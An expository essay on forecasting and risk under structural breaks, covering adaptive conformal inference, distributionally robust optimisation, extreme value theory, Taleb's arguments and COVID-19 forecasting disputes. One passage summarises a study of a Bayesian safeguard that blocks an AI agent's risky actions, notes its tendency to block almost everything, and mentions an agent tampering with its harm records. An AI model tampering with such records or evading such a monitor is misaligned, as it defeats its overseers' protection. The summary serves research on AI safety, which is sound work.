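With a target and starting level of 0.1 and a step of 0.005, the average miss rate is within 18.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 rounds, and within 1.8 points after 10,000. Most of this allowance is for too few misses. The level starts at 0.1 and can't go below −0.005, so there can be at most 0.105/0.005 = 21 more misses than the target rate implies. Over the first 1,000 rounds, that limits the miss rate to 12.1%.

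This tighter limit depends on the level at the start of the period. After a quiet spell the level may be much higher, which allows more misses. A larger step would shorten the longest possible run of misses but make the sets fluctuate more when nothing has changed. Gibbs and Candès show that the best step depends on how fast conditions are changing, which the forecaster usually doesn't know.

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on stock volatility, measured as the squared daily return. A GARCH model, refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days, supplied the forecasts, and the target coverage was 90%. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, intervals with a fixed level fell well short of the target during the 2008 financial crisis, while ACI stayed close to it. The paper features four of the twelve stocks tested, chosen because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, but ACI did well on all twelve.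 However, they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, so 25 consecutive misses would lower it by only five percentage points.

### Twenty-five breaches in one crisis

A bank that sets a daily loss limit meant to hold on 99% of days meets its target exactly if losses exceed the limit on 25 of 2,500 trading days, a span of about ten years. All 25 breaches may fall on consecutive trading days, in a crisis that lasts five weeks. Banks' Value-at-Risk records showed a milder form of this pattern up to and through the 2007–08 crisis.

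ACI does not rule this out. Suppose the bank uses ACI with a 1% target, a starting level of 0.01 and a step of 0.005. Each day without a breach raises the working level by 0.00005. If markets grow steadily calmer and there are no breaches for 2,475 days, the level reaches about 0.134, so the bank sets its limit near the 87th percentile of past losses instead of the 99th. A crisis then begins, and losses exceed the limit on each of the next 25 days. Each breach lowers the level by 0.00495, so after the 25th it is back at 0.01, and the average breach rate over the ten years is exactly 1%.

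Three more breaches could follow before the level fell below zero. The method would then set an infinite loss limit, which can't be breached, and keep it for 97 trading days while the level recovered. An infinite limit protects the average, but a bank can't use it to decide how much capital to hold.

A forecaster could even meet the target using only useless sets. Repeatedly issuing the set of all possible outcomes nine times and then an empty set once gives long-run coverage of exactly 90% on any sequence. In their later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2023), Gibbs and Candès acknowledge a related criticism of ACI, first made by other researchers, that the working level may swing between too high and too low without ever settling at the right value, and the errors may cancel in the average.

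The count of misses also doesn't reflect their size. A loss one dollar over the limit and a loss that bankrupts the bank each count as one miss. If the bankrupting loss comes early, the bank won't survive long enough for later periods without misses to bring its average back to the target.

A supervisor could look for clusters of breaches with one of the selection rules used to test forecasters. For example, the breach rate should also be 1% on days right after a breach. In the ten-year example, 24 of the 2,500 days come right after a breach, and a breach occurs on all 24. The bank could adopt a method that is calibrated on those days too, but that guarantee would again apply only in the long run. A rule that selects the days of the first nationwide fall in house prices covers only one crisis, which may have far too few days for a long-run guarantee to be meaningful.

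### Recovering faster after a break

Gibbs and Candès (2023) tried to make coverage hold over shorter periods by running several copies of ACI with different step sizes, from 0.001 to 0.128 in their experiments, and giving more weight to the copies that had done well recently. When conditions start to change quickly, the copies with larger steps get more weight. The method adapted faster in simulations with sudden jumps than an alternative that gave old and recent performance similar weight, but it did slightly worse when conditions stayed the same.

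The method's guarantee covers every time interval of a chosen length. It bounds the average excess loss from using a level other than the ideal one, with one term that shrinks as the interval gets longer and another that depends on how much the ideal level moved during the interval. But the constants are large. For an interval of 500 rounds with no shift and a 10% target, the bound on the excess is more than 0.7, while the ideal level's own average loss is only about 0.045. The theorem therefore describes how performance depends on the amount of change, and the evidence that the method works well over a few hundred rounds comes from experiments.

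The method also loses part of ACI's original guarantee. Gibbs and Candès prove that average coverage converges exactly to the target if certain settings shrink to zero over time, but the method then relies more on old data and adapts more slowly. They recommend keeping the settings constant or nearly constant and accept a small long-run bias, which they found mattered little in practice in their examples.

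Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution*, change the list of past errors instead. ACI normally keeps each error as it was when the forecast was made. Just after a break, an out-of-date model makes large errors, which stay in the list and keep the intervals wide even after the model has learned the new conditions. Jun and Ohn refit the model after every outcome and recompute each error in a recent window with that case left out of the fit. For some kinds of regression, an algebraic shortcut gives all these errors without refitting the model hundreds of times.

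In one simulation, the relation between ten inputs and the outcome changed abruptly after 250 of 1,000 rounds. With the same type of regression and a 90% target, ordinary ACI covered 95.5% of cases with an average interval width of 4.13, while the adjusted version covered 90.5% with an average width of 2.89. Jun and Ohn also tested the method on the share price of the insurer AIG before and after its collapse on 15 September 2008. The adjusted version's coverage stayed nearly constant, while coverage for the methods that kept their old errors dropped sharply and then slowly recovered.

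These results depend on the window length, which Jun and Ohn fixed at 250 rounds. They leave choosing the length from the data to future work. Their theorem covers only the long-run average, so the evidence for faster recovery is experimental.

### What it costs to enforce the average

A forecaster who adopts a long-run guarantee as protection against change may find that conditions never change. Ordinary conformal prediction would then have been enough. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out how much accuracy the guarantee costs in that case. They require that on every possible sequence, and after every number of rounds T,

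|average miss rate − α| ≤ κT^(−β),

where κ is a constant of at least one half and β lies between 0 and 1. The number of misses may therefore differ from its target by up to κT^(1−β). A larger β makes the constraint stricter, and with β = 1 the permitted difference never grows. ACI with a constant step satisfies the constraint at β = 1 if κ is large enough.

They then suppose that the cases are in fact independent draws from one distribution, and that the errors have a continuous distribution. They compare the forecaster with an oracle whose coverage is exactly right in every round given the past, and count the rounds in which only one of the two covers the outcome. The smallest expected count that any method can guarantee grows as T^max(1/2, β). The √T growth comes from not knowing the distribution and would occur even without the constraint. The constraint makes the count grow faster only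 when β is above 1/2.

The threshold is at one half because the number of misses varies by chance. With a 10% target and 10,000 rounds, the oracle misses 1,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 × 10,000) = 30. If a constraint permitted a difference of only two misses, even the oracle would have to keep correcting for chance by making some sets too wide and others too narrow, although its original sets were exactly right.

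Gui and colleagues show that a simple method achieves the best possible rate. It uses ordinary conformal prediction unless the next outcome could break the constraint. It then issues the set of all possible outcomes if a miss would break the constraint, or the empty set if a hit would. They also analyse a version of ACI whose steps shrink over time. Under somewhat stronger assumptions about the errors, its disagreement with the oracle grows as T^((1+β)/2), which is faster than the simple method's for every β between 0 and 1. The figures below are for 10,000 rounds with all constants set to one, so they are useful only for comparison.

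| β | Permitted difference in number of misses | Lowest achievable disagreement with the oracle | Disagreement of ACI with shrinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 631 | 100 | 398 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 631 | 2,512 |

This result describes what is lost in exchange for the guarantee when nothing changes, and it doesn't measure how wide the sets are. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative and coverage close to the target in each round when conditions drift.

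Even the strictest constraint that leaves the rate unchanged, with β and κ both at one half, allows the bank's ten-year pattern of breaches. After 2,475 days without a breach, the bank is 24.75 breaches below its target, within the 24.87 the constraint allows. The 25 consecutive breaches then bring the total back to the target. Another 25 could follow immediately, for a run of 50, without violating the constraint on any day.

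## Estimating conservatively against a set of possible worlds

A long-run guarantee can hold even if a bank breaches its loss limit 25 days in a row, but the bank needs enough capital on each of those days. One response is to choose an ambiguity set, a collection of probability distributions that might be true, and use the highest risk estimate that any of them gives rather than a single best estimate. If the true distribution is in the set, the true risk of the next case is no higher than this estimate, even just after a structural break. The difficulty is ensuring that the set contains the true distribution.

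### Planning for the worst distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies this idea to decisions. For each decision x, a planner finds the highest expected loss under any distribution P in the ambiguity set 𝒫. The planner then picks the decision for which this figure is lowest:

minimise over x the maximum over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)],

where Z is the uncertain outcome and ℓ is the loss. Suppose a firm can pay 3 million dollars to insure against a loss of 100 million. If it puts the probability of the loss at 1%, the expected loss is 1 million and the insurance looks too expensive. If its ambiguity set allows probabilities of up to 6%, the worst expected loss is 6 million and the firm buys.

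*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) credits Herbert Scarf with pioneering distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) in 1958. He studied a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Robust optimisation, a stricter method, ignores probabilities and prepares for the worst single outcome. It was often too cautious to use, which is partly why researchers turned to DRO.

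The decision theorists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), derived the same rule, called maxmin, from a short list of assumptions about a person's preferences. Someone who follows it on Ellsberg's urn judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning, and so prefers red to yellow because the urn may hold no yellow balls. One of the assumptions, uncertainty aversion, is that a person who is indifferent between two bets likes a coin toss between them at least as much as either one. In Ellsberg's urn, tossing a coin to choose between black and yellow gives exactly a one-third chance of winning, whatever the mixture, so the toss removes the uncertainty.

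They proved that anyone whose preferences meet these assumptions acts as if maximising the lowest expected utility over some set of distributions. The set comes from the person's preferences and not from data, so the theorem gives a reason to use the worst case over a set but does not guarantee that the set contains the true distribution.

Engineers developed robust control to design systems that keep working when the model behind them is somewhat wrong, and Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought it into economics. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) describes a decision maker playing a game against an imaginary opponent, who distorts the model's probabilities within a fixed limit to do as much damage as possible. *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) separates two kinds of doubt. A lender with one model for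 booms and another for recessions might not know how much weight to give each. It might also suspect that both models are slightly wrong, and then its set of possible distributions should include those close to each model as well as mixtures of the two.

### When the baseline probability is zero

Most modern ambiguity sets contain every distribution within some distance, called the radius, of a baseline estimate. Robust control usually measures this distance by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, also known as relative entropy. It is the average strength of the evidence that one observation from the alternative distribution would provide against the baseline. If the baseline gives an event probability p and the alternative gives it q, the smallest divergence that allows this change is

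q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For an event with a baseline probability of 1%, a KL radius of 0.05 allows probabilities of up to about 5.5%. A set based on total variation distance with the same radius allows up to 6%, five percentage points above the baseline, so the two sets give almost equally conservative estimates for this event.

If the baseline gives an event probability zero, the total variation set still includes distributions that give it a probability of up to 5%. Every distribution in a KL set gives it zero, however large the set's finite radius. The KL formula contains q/p, which is infinite when p is zero and q is positive, because a single occurrence would prove the baseline wrong. If the firm's baseline gives its 100-million-dollar loss a probability of zero, a planner using the KL set would pay nothing for insurance, while one using the total variation set would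 pay up to 5 million dollars.

| Baseline probability | Highest probability, KL radius 0.05 | Highest probability, reversed KL radius 0.05 | Highest probability, total variation radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| 0.01% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 0.0001% | 0.64% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 4.9% | 5.0% |

The worst case in the KL set raises a one-in-a-million probability more than 6,000-fold but leaves a probability of zero unchanged. A modeller could not realistically collect enough data to tell which of those two baselines is right. In practice the baseline is often the observed frequencies, so every event that has never happened starts at zero. The problem is worse when outcomes vary continuously, as the size of a loss does. Every distribution in a KL set around the data then allows only losses identical to past ones, and *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization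 Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) concludes that such a set contains the true distribution with probability zero.

Swapping the two distributions in the formula removes this problem. When the baseline consists of observed frequencies, the reversed set contains every distribution that makes the data reasonably likely. For example, after 1,000 runs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure probability. This is the highest failure probability in a reversed set with a radius of about 0.003.

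Even a total variation set may leave out unprecedented events. Kuhn and colleagues report that most of the literature uses a restricted version that allows only events possible under the baseline. An analyst who reads that a model is "robust to total variation shifts of 5%" would need to check which version the claim refers to.

### How far away is an unprecedented event?

Total variation distance ignores how different two outcomes are. Moving 1% of the probability from a small loss to a slightly larger one produces the same distance as moving it from a small loss to bankruptcy. The worst distribution in the set therefore puts as much probability as the radius allows on the worst outcome on the planner's list. If that outcome is a loss of 1 billion dollars, a radius of 0.05 can add as much as 50 million to the expected loss. Extending the list to a loss of 10 billion raises that to 500 million,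 so the result depends more on where the list ends than on the data.

Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart outcomes are. It is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, where each movement counts as the amount moved times the distance between the outcomes. Suppose the lender's records show default rates among salaried borrowers of about 1% in every year, and it wants to allow for a depression in which 33% default. The distance between those outcomes is 32 percentage points. With a radius of half a percentage point, the set allows such a depression a probability of up to 0.5/32, or about 1.6%, although the lender has never seen one.

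A Wasserstein set can include an event that has never occurred, but the planner must list it as a possible outcome and place it at a finite distance from the observed ones. The default rate gives a natural distance for a depression, but not for a government decree that suspends all repayments. The decree's probability can be as high as 5% if the lender sets the distance at 10 points, but only 0.5% at 100 points. Both figures depend entirely on the lender's judgment of how remote the decree is. A larger radius won't add the decree to the set if the lender never thought of it.

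These conditions are easiest to meet when an unprecedented event is a new combination of familiar parts. *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties* (Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim, 2020) considers how to plan networks whose components occasionally fail. A network with 30 components has more than a billion possible combinations of failures. A planner can describe all of them, even though hardly any will appear in the records.

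In their small example, goods flow through three intermediate nodes that can fail, and the planner decides how much capacity to build on each route. Plans based on observed frequencies needed at least 1,000 records to come within 5% of the lowest possible cost. Plans based on a Wasserstein set with a radius of 0.001 did much better. The distance between two outcomes was the number of nodes that failed in one but not the other. If the records contain no failures, the set includes distributions in which a given node fails with a probability of up to 0.1%, or all three fail together with a probability of up to 0.03%.

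At every radius, a total variation set did no better than the observed frequencies. It allowed for failures, but its worst case put all the extra probability on the loss of every node. Capacity on any route is useless when every node is lost, so the planner had no reason to prepare for the smaller failures that capacity could have covered.

The Wasserstein plan also makes the questionable assumption that failures are roughly independent. Subramanyam and colleagues want rarer outcomes to lie further from normal operation, and counting failed nodes achieves this if the assumption holds. But they also point out that one failed power line often causes others to fail. A cascade that takes out all three nodes may be more likely than the loss of exactly two, even though it counts as further from normal operation. The bankers who expected BBB tranches to fail separately made a similar mistake.

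### The most alarming theory that is still plausible

An ambiguity set can also consist of rival explanations of the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such a set as a safeguard for AI agents. Before an agent acts, a separate system calculates an upper bound on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound is too high. If the set contains the correct explanation, the highest estimate of harm from any explanation in the set can't be lower than the correct one's, even though nobody knows which explanation is correct.

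Not every theory deserves a seat on the committee. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory, updates it on the data, and ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this bound is never below the true probability of harm, as long as

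α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

The proof uses the fact that, if the true theory generates the data, the chance that Bayesian updating ever lowers its probability below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it never falls that low, its probability stays above α. The true theory then always passes the test, because the combined probability of any group of theories is at most one. The data don't have to be exchangeable, because a theory can include a change at a particular time.

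In the example of the machine with 1,000 clean runs, the analyst put the risk of failure at 0.1%, with a 1% chance that a weaker part had raised it to 10%. Averaging over both possibilities gave a risk of about 0.2%. To be 95% sure of keeping the weaker-part theory if it is true, the analyst needs α below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Setting α to 0.0004 gives a bound of 10%, compared with the average of 0.2%.

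Suppose the manufacturer has fitted a part that will certainly fail, and the analyst gave this theory a prior probability of 0.01%. At the same α, the set leaves the theory out, and the bound stays at 10% although the true risk is 100%. An analyst who had thought of neither switch would have a bound of 0.1%. The guarantee covers only theories with a large enough prior probability, and a theory that nobody included has a prior of zero. The KL set has the same limit, but for events rather than explanations.

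Keeping less favoured theories can still protect against an error that the data would never reveal. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory that predicts harm and another that predicts what the system will record as harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two make the same predictions, as "green" and "grue" do before the date in grue's definition. Because the data come from the records, new data will favour the wrong theory if the records become inaccurate. With a small enough α, both theories remain in the set until that happens, so the system can block actions that count as tampering with the records under the correct theory.

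### Choosing the radius

In all of these methods, someone has to decide how large the set should be. One approach makes it just large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence, given the amount of data. Subramanyam and colleagues prove that a Wasserstein radius of

D√((S ln(N + 1) + ln(1/β))/(2N))

is sufficient, where N is the number of records, S the number of possible outcomes, D the greatest distance between two of them, and β the permitted chance of error. For the three-node network, S is 8 and D is 3. With 1,000 records and 95% confidence, the formula gives a radius of about 0.51, roughly 500 times the 0.001 that worked well in their example. If the records contained no failures, a set this large would allow all three nodes to fail with a probability of up to 17%.

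The formula also assumes that all the records come from the distribution that will produce the next outcome. It accounts for a shortage of data but not for a change in conditions. With a million records the radius shrinks to about 0.02, although a million quiet days provide little evidence of how the network will behave after a structural break.

Because guaranteed radii tend to be large, planners often try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out past data. But held-out data contain no unprecedented events, so any allowance for such events only lowers a radius's score. Economists who use robust control often include the models that a statistical test on the available data could not reliably reject. The test rules out models that past data contradict, but it can't rule out a change that hasn't happened yet, however large. A radius meant to protect against a break has to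 come from a judgment about how far conditions could move.

### Estimates too pessimistic to act on

A larger set gives more protection, but it can also make an unlikely danger dominate every decision. *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planner deciding how much generating capacity to add to a power system. Demand is 1, 1.5 or 2 units in normal conditions, and 4 units in an extreme event with an estimated probability of 1%. The worst distribution in a Wasserstein set with a radius of 0.15 moves 7.5 percentage points of probability from a demand of 2 to a demand of 4. This raises the probability of the extreme event to 8.5% and the best addition to capacity from 0.5 to 1.5 units.

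The costs explain why the decision changes so sharply. Beyond the first 0.5 units, each extra unit of capacity costs 0.4 and saves 9 only if the extreme event occurs. It is worth buying if the event's probability is above 0.4/9, or about 4.4%. If the 1% estimate is right, the planner spends 0.4 to save an average of 0.09. But if that estimate comes from one event in 100 independent records, it is not very reliable. With a true probability of 4.4%, about 6% of sets of 100 records would contain at most one event.

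Shen and colleagues reduce the exaggeration by adding a KL term to the Wasserstein distance, which penalizes large relative increases in probability. In their example, the worst-case probability of the extreme event falls from 8.5% to 4.79%, still just above the level at which adding capacity is worthwhile. However, the KL term also brings back the zero-probability problem. They prove that every distribution in the new set gives probability only to scenarios in the reference data, so a rare event that the planner has left out gets no weight.

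The Bayesian bound has similar difficulties. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. The agent began with 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee required α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the safeguard blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to one, the safeguard blocked very few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a safeguard that averaged the theories' estimates, which has no such guarantee. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit excessive caution as an open problem, since some simple theories will fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

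### Capital rules based on a past crisis

Bank regulators use a small ambiguity set. Before 2008, a bank's capital requirement for trading losses depended mainly on its recent Value-at-Risk (VaR), which was lowest after long calm periods. In 2009 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, added stressed VaR to the requirement. To calculate it, a bank applies the market movements from a past year of severe stress to its current positions. The bank must choose a year in which those positions would have lost money, and for many banks it was 2008.

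The requirement is roughly three times the recent VaR plus three times the stressed VaR. A bank with a recent VaR of 10 million dollars and a stressed VaR of 40 million needs 3 × 10 + 3 × 40 = 150 million in capital. If a crisis as bad as the stress year raises recent VaR to 40 million, the requirement rises by 60%, to 240 million. Under the old rule it would have quadrupled, from 30 million to 120 million, just when capital was hardest to raise.

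The multiplier of three offers some protection against losses larger than any in the data. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations. Among all symmetric distributions with the same standard deviation, the 99% VaR can reach 7.07 standard deviations, about three times as large. This is a worst case over an ambiguity set of the kind Scarf used, which fixes the mean and variance but not the shape. It treats the standard deviation as known, so under the worst-case distribution the multiplier leaves no margin for a rise in volatility.

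The stress year can only come from the past. If the rule had applied in 2006, banks would have had to choose a year before the housing bust, and many of the mortgage securities they held had not existed in any earlier crisis. A later Basel standard requires banks to search for the stress year back to at least 2007. For prices that a bank can't observe often enough to model, the standard sets capital by a stress scenario, so the protection depends on how severe a scenario the bank and its supervisor are willing to imagine.

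### Caution about one risk that raises another

Being conservative about a single probability is safe only if the precaution carries little risk of its own. Suppose a hospital with 100 patients has to decide whether to evacuate before a storm. It estimates a 1% chance of a flood that would kill them all if they stayed, and a 2% chance for each patient of dying during the move. On average, one patient would die if they stayed and two would die if they evacuated, so the hospital should not evacuate. If it raises only the flood risk by five percentage points, the average number of deaths from staying rises to six, and it should evacuate. But it may know just as little about the risk of the move. If it raises that risk by five points as well, the average number of deaths from evacuating rises to seven, and it should again keep the patients where they are.

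DRO can handle this if the planner includes every important consequence in the loss and every uncertain probability in the set. It leads to bad decisions when the planner treats one option as free of risk. The AI safeguard is based on the assumption that blocking an action does no harm, which is reasonable for an agent playing a slot machine but not for one controlling a patient's ventilator.

Bank rules have had this problem. Before the crisis, American banks had to hold about 4 dollars of capital for every 100 dollars of ordinary home loans, but only 1.60 for AAA-rated securities backed by such loans. Caution about the loans therefore gave banks a reason to replace them with securities whose ratings turned out to be far less reliable. A requirement that rises in a crisis can also protect one bank while harming others. A bank can meet it by selling assets, but if many banks sell at once,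 prices fall and every bank's VaR goes up.

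## Estimating the tail, and the case that it cannot be estimated

A capital rule based on a past crisis prepares a bank for a repeat of that crisis, but the next loss may be larger than any on record. Extreme value theory (EVT), a branch of statistics, estimates the chance of such losses by extrapolating from the large losses already seen. Taleb argues that in economic life these estimates are too unreliable to act on, and that people should limit what they can lose instead of trying to forecast it.

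### Extending the pattern of large losses

Suppose a bank loses more than 10 million dollars on 2% of trading days. It wants to know the loss it will exceed on only one day in 100,000, or about once in 400 years. Conformal prediction would need at least 99,999 exchangeable past days to give a finite answer. Extreme value theory (EVT) can give one from a few thousand days, because it assumes the far tail continues a pattern visible in less extreme losses.

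This assumption has a theorem behind it. August Balkema and Laurens de Haan in 1974, and James Pickands in 1975, showed that for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold come closer to a single family of curves as the threshold rises. The family is called the generalised Pareto distribution. If u is the threshold and y is the excess over it, then for a high enough threshold

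P(loss > u + y, given loss > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale, σ, sets the size of a typical excess. The shape, ξ, determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. If the shape is negative, losses have an upper limit. If it is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). If it is positive, losses have no upper limit, and the tail gets fatter as ξ rises.

When a share ζ of all days exceeds the threshold, the loss that the bank exceeds with probability p is

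x = u + (σ/ξ) × ((ζ/p)^ξ − 1).

For this bank, u is 10 million and ζ/p is 0.02/0.00001 = 2,000. If the scale is 5 million and the shape is 0.25, then 2,000^0.25 is about 6.69 and the loss is 10 + 20 × 5.69, or about 124 million. The table shows the loss for this shape and two others, along with the tail parameter α, which is 1/ξ. Far out in the tail, a loss twice as large is about 2^α times as rare.

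| Shape ξ | Tail parameter α | Expected days with losses above 30 million, in ten years | Loss exceeded on 1 day in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.7 | 67 million |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.1 | 124 million |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 259 million |

In ten years, the bank has 2,500 trading days and about 50 losses above the threshold. The three shapes predict roughly two, three and five losses above 30 million, and any of these counts could easily occur by chance under any of the shapes. Yet the highest estimate of the 1-in-100,000 loss is almost four times the lowest.

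Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, estimates the shape ξ with a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. With 50 losses and a true shape of 0.25, the standard error is 0.18, so estimates will typically fall between −0.1 and 0.6. If the scale is 5 million, the 1-in-100,000 loss is 37 million at the low end of that range and 800 million at the high end. Overestimates of the shape tend to come with underestimates of the scale, but allowing for this only narrows the range of losses to roughly 44 to 580 million.

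To estimate the shape to within 0.05 either way, the bank would need about 2,400 losses above the threshold, which would take 480 years. By then it would expect to have suffered the 1-in-100,000 loss. A lower threshold would supply more losses, but the formula is an approximation that gets worse as the threshold falls. Raising the threshold to 20 million would leave only about ten losses.

All of this assumes a stable process. EVT can handle clusters of volatile days as long as the overall pattern doesn't change over time, but a structural break changes that pattern. If losses above 10 million become five times as common, a loss of 124 million comes once in 20,000 days instead of once in 100,000, even if the shape and scale stay the same.

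The tail also has to be regular, which means roughly that the pattern above the threshold continues all the way out. Suppose that once in 50,000 days a rogue trader costs the bank 1 billion dollars. Ten years of records have a 95% chance of containing no such day. From those records, the bank might fit a shape of 0.1 and estimate the 1-in-100,000 loss at 67 million dollars, when the true figure is at least 1 billion. The theorem is still correct, but it applies at thresholds so high that the bank has no data above them.

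### Taleb's fourth quadrant

*The Black Swan* divides random quantities between two imaginary countries, Mediocristan and Extremistan. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) illustrates the difference with a group of 1,000 people. Adding the heaviest person on the planet barely changes the group's total weight, so weight belongs to Mediocristan. Wealth belongs to Extremistan because adding Bill Gates enormously increases the group's total wealth.

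The essay also separates decisions that depend only on whether an event happens, such as a bet on an election, from those that also depend on size, such as an investment, where the amount of money at stake matters. Taleb's "fourth quadrant" contains decisions that depend on size and involve quantities from Extremistan. He advises against basing these decisions on statistical claims, but accepts using the best available model elsewhere.

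The bank's losses show why good calibration doesn't help much here. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance each day of losing more than 10 million is calibrated under all three shapes in the table. But losses above 100 million average 116 million with a shape of 0.1 and 168 million with a shape of 0.4. Taleb similarly writes that many people predicted the First World War but nobody predicted its magnitude.

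Taleb's main argument is that the rarer an event is, the more its estimated probability depends on theory. He estimates that it takes perhaps 3,000 days of data to measure the frequency of an event that happens once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 or more for one that happens once in 5,000. When an event is too rare for the available data, the forecaster has to choose a distribution and extrapolate, and many distributions fit the same data. In August 2007, the *Wall Street Journal* quoted a financial economist who was surprised by a string of market events that should have happened once in 10,000 years. Taleb noted that the economist could not have learned that frequency from experience, so the figure must have come from a model.

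*Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) supports the argument with daily prices for 43 economic variables, such as currencies, commodities and share indices. Falls of more than 5 times the average daily move averaged 6.7 times that move, falls of more than 10 times averaged 14.7, and falls of more than 20 times averaged 38.8, although there were only 11 falls that large. Under a normal distribution, the average would stay close to the threshold. Taleb also measured kurtosis, a standard gauge of fat tails that is based on the sum of each move raised to the fourth power. A single day accounted for 79% of that sum for the S&P 500 share index over 56 years. With normally distributed data, the largest of 10,000 daily moves would account for about 0.6%.

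He then estimated α in more than 40,000 samples of economic data and found an average error of more than 1. By his calculations, an even smaller change in α could multiply the expected loss beyond a given level more than tenfold. Stress tests based on past data have a similar problem, because the total of a variable's moves beyond 7% in one year did not appear to predict the total for the next year, although its average move did.

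Taleb dismissed EVT in 2008 because it needs the same unknowable parameter. Twelve years later, he and two co-authors recommended it for pandemics and wrote that the tail parameter becomes clear rather quickly. The later position requires less precision, since even a rough value of α can show that a past average is worthless as a forecast. The bank would need a much more precise value to estimate its 1-in-100,000 loss.

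### Changing what can be lost

Taleb's alternative is to change the exposure. If the bank can cap its daily loss at 50 million, its 1-in-100,000 loss is 50 million for every shape in the table. It can then decide how much capital it needs to survive, even if it doesn't know which shape is right.

An investor can cap losses by buying insurance or taking smaller positions. Taleb also describes a "barbell" portfolio, with, say, 90% of the money in Treasury bills and 10% in very risky assets. If the bills are safe, the investor can lose at most 10%. Another method is redundancy, such as holding spare capital that earns little in normal times. Taleb compares redundancy to an option because it costs money and may become necessary for survival.

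By contrast, a limit on the probability of a loss, such as Value-at-Risk, does not limit how large the loss can be. Taleb's example is the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which he says predicted a credit crisis but needed rescuing because it did not anticipate how bad the crisis would be.

Taleb acknowledges in a footnote that an insurer may cap what it pays on each claim and still face a total so large that the caps hardly matter. An insurer with a cap of 1 million on each of 100,000 houses could owe 100 billion after one earthquake. Despite the caps, it would have to judge how many houses could collapse at once.

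### The dispute over COVID-19

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published an exchange about the pandemic in which Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argued that forecasting a single number of deaths made no sense even if the number turned out to be right. They cited an analysis by Cirillo and Taleb of 72 past epidemics, which estimated α at less than 1. A distribution with α below 1 has no finite mean, so the average of past cases does not converge as more cases are added. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the true mean must be finite, but we can learn little about it from 72 epidemics.

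Sample averages can be unreliable even when the mean exists. Taleb and colleagues consider a distribution with an α of about 1.13, in which 20% of cases account for 80% of the total. A sample average from it needs about 10^14 observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 draws from a normal distribution. As a rule of thumb, they treat averages as impossible to forecast in practice when α is 2.5 or less. The bank's losses would fall within that range with a shape of 0.4 but not with 0.25, and the bank can't determine which applies from ten years of data.

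Epidemics also magnify small errors in the estimated growth rate because they grow exponentially. If 1,000 infections grow continuously at 10% a day, there will be about 403,000 after 60 days. If the true rate is 8%, there will be 122,000, and if it is 12%, 1.34 million. The average of the last two figures is about 730,000, far above the forecast made with the average rate. This is why Taleb and colleagues say that uncertainty about growth raises the expected number of deaths, and that more uncertainty strengthens the case for acting early.

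They limit this argument to risks that multiply across a population. Car accidents can kill many people each year, but one accident doesn't cause the next. For a contagious disease, they want evidence that it is harmless before authorities relax, and they recommend early, fairly cheap measures such as quarantines for travellers, limits on superspreading events and face masks. They think lockdowns become necessary when authorities fail to take such measures in time.

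Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, agreed that the forecasts had been poor but drew a different lesson. They compared projections cited by New York's governor, that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, with the 18,569 patients in hospital with the virus on 10 April 2020. Another model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, and the actual number was 896. Such comparisons can be unfair to a forecast that persuaded people to stay at home. Some forecasts were also too low. Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, pointed out that Ioannidis himself had estimated in April that the disease would kill fewer than 40,000 Americans that season. By the end of June the count was about 122,700.

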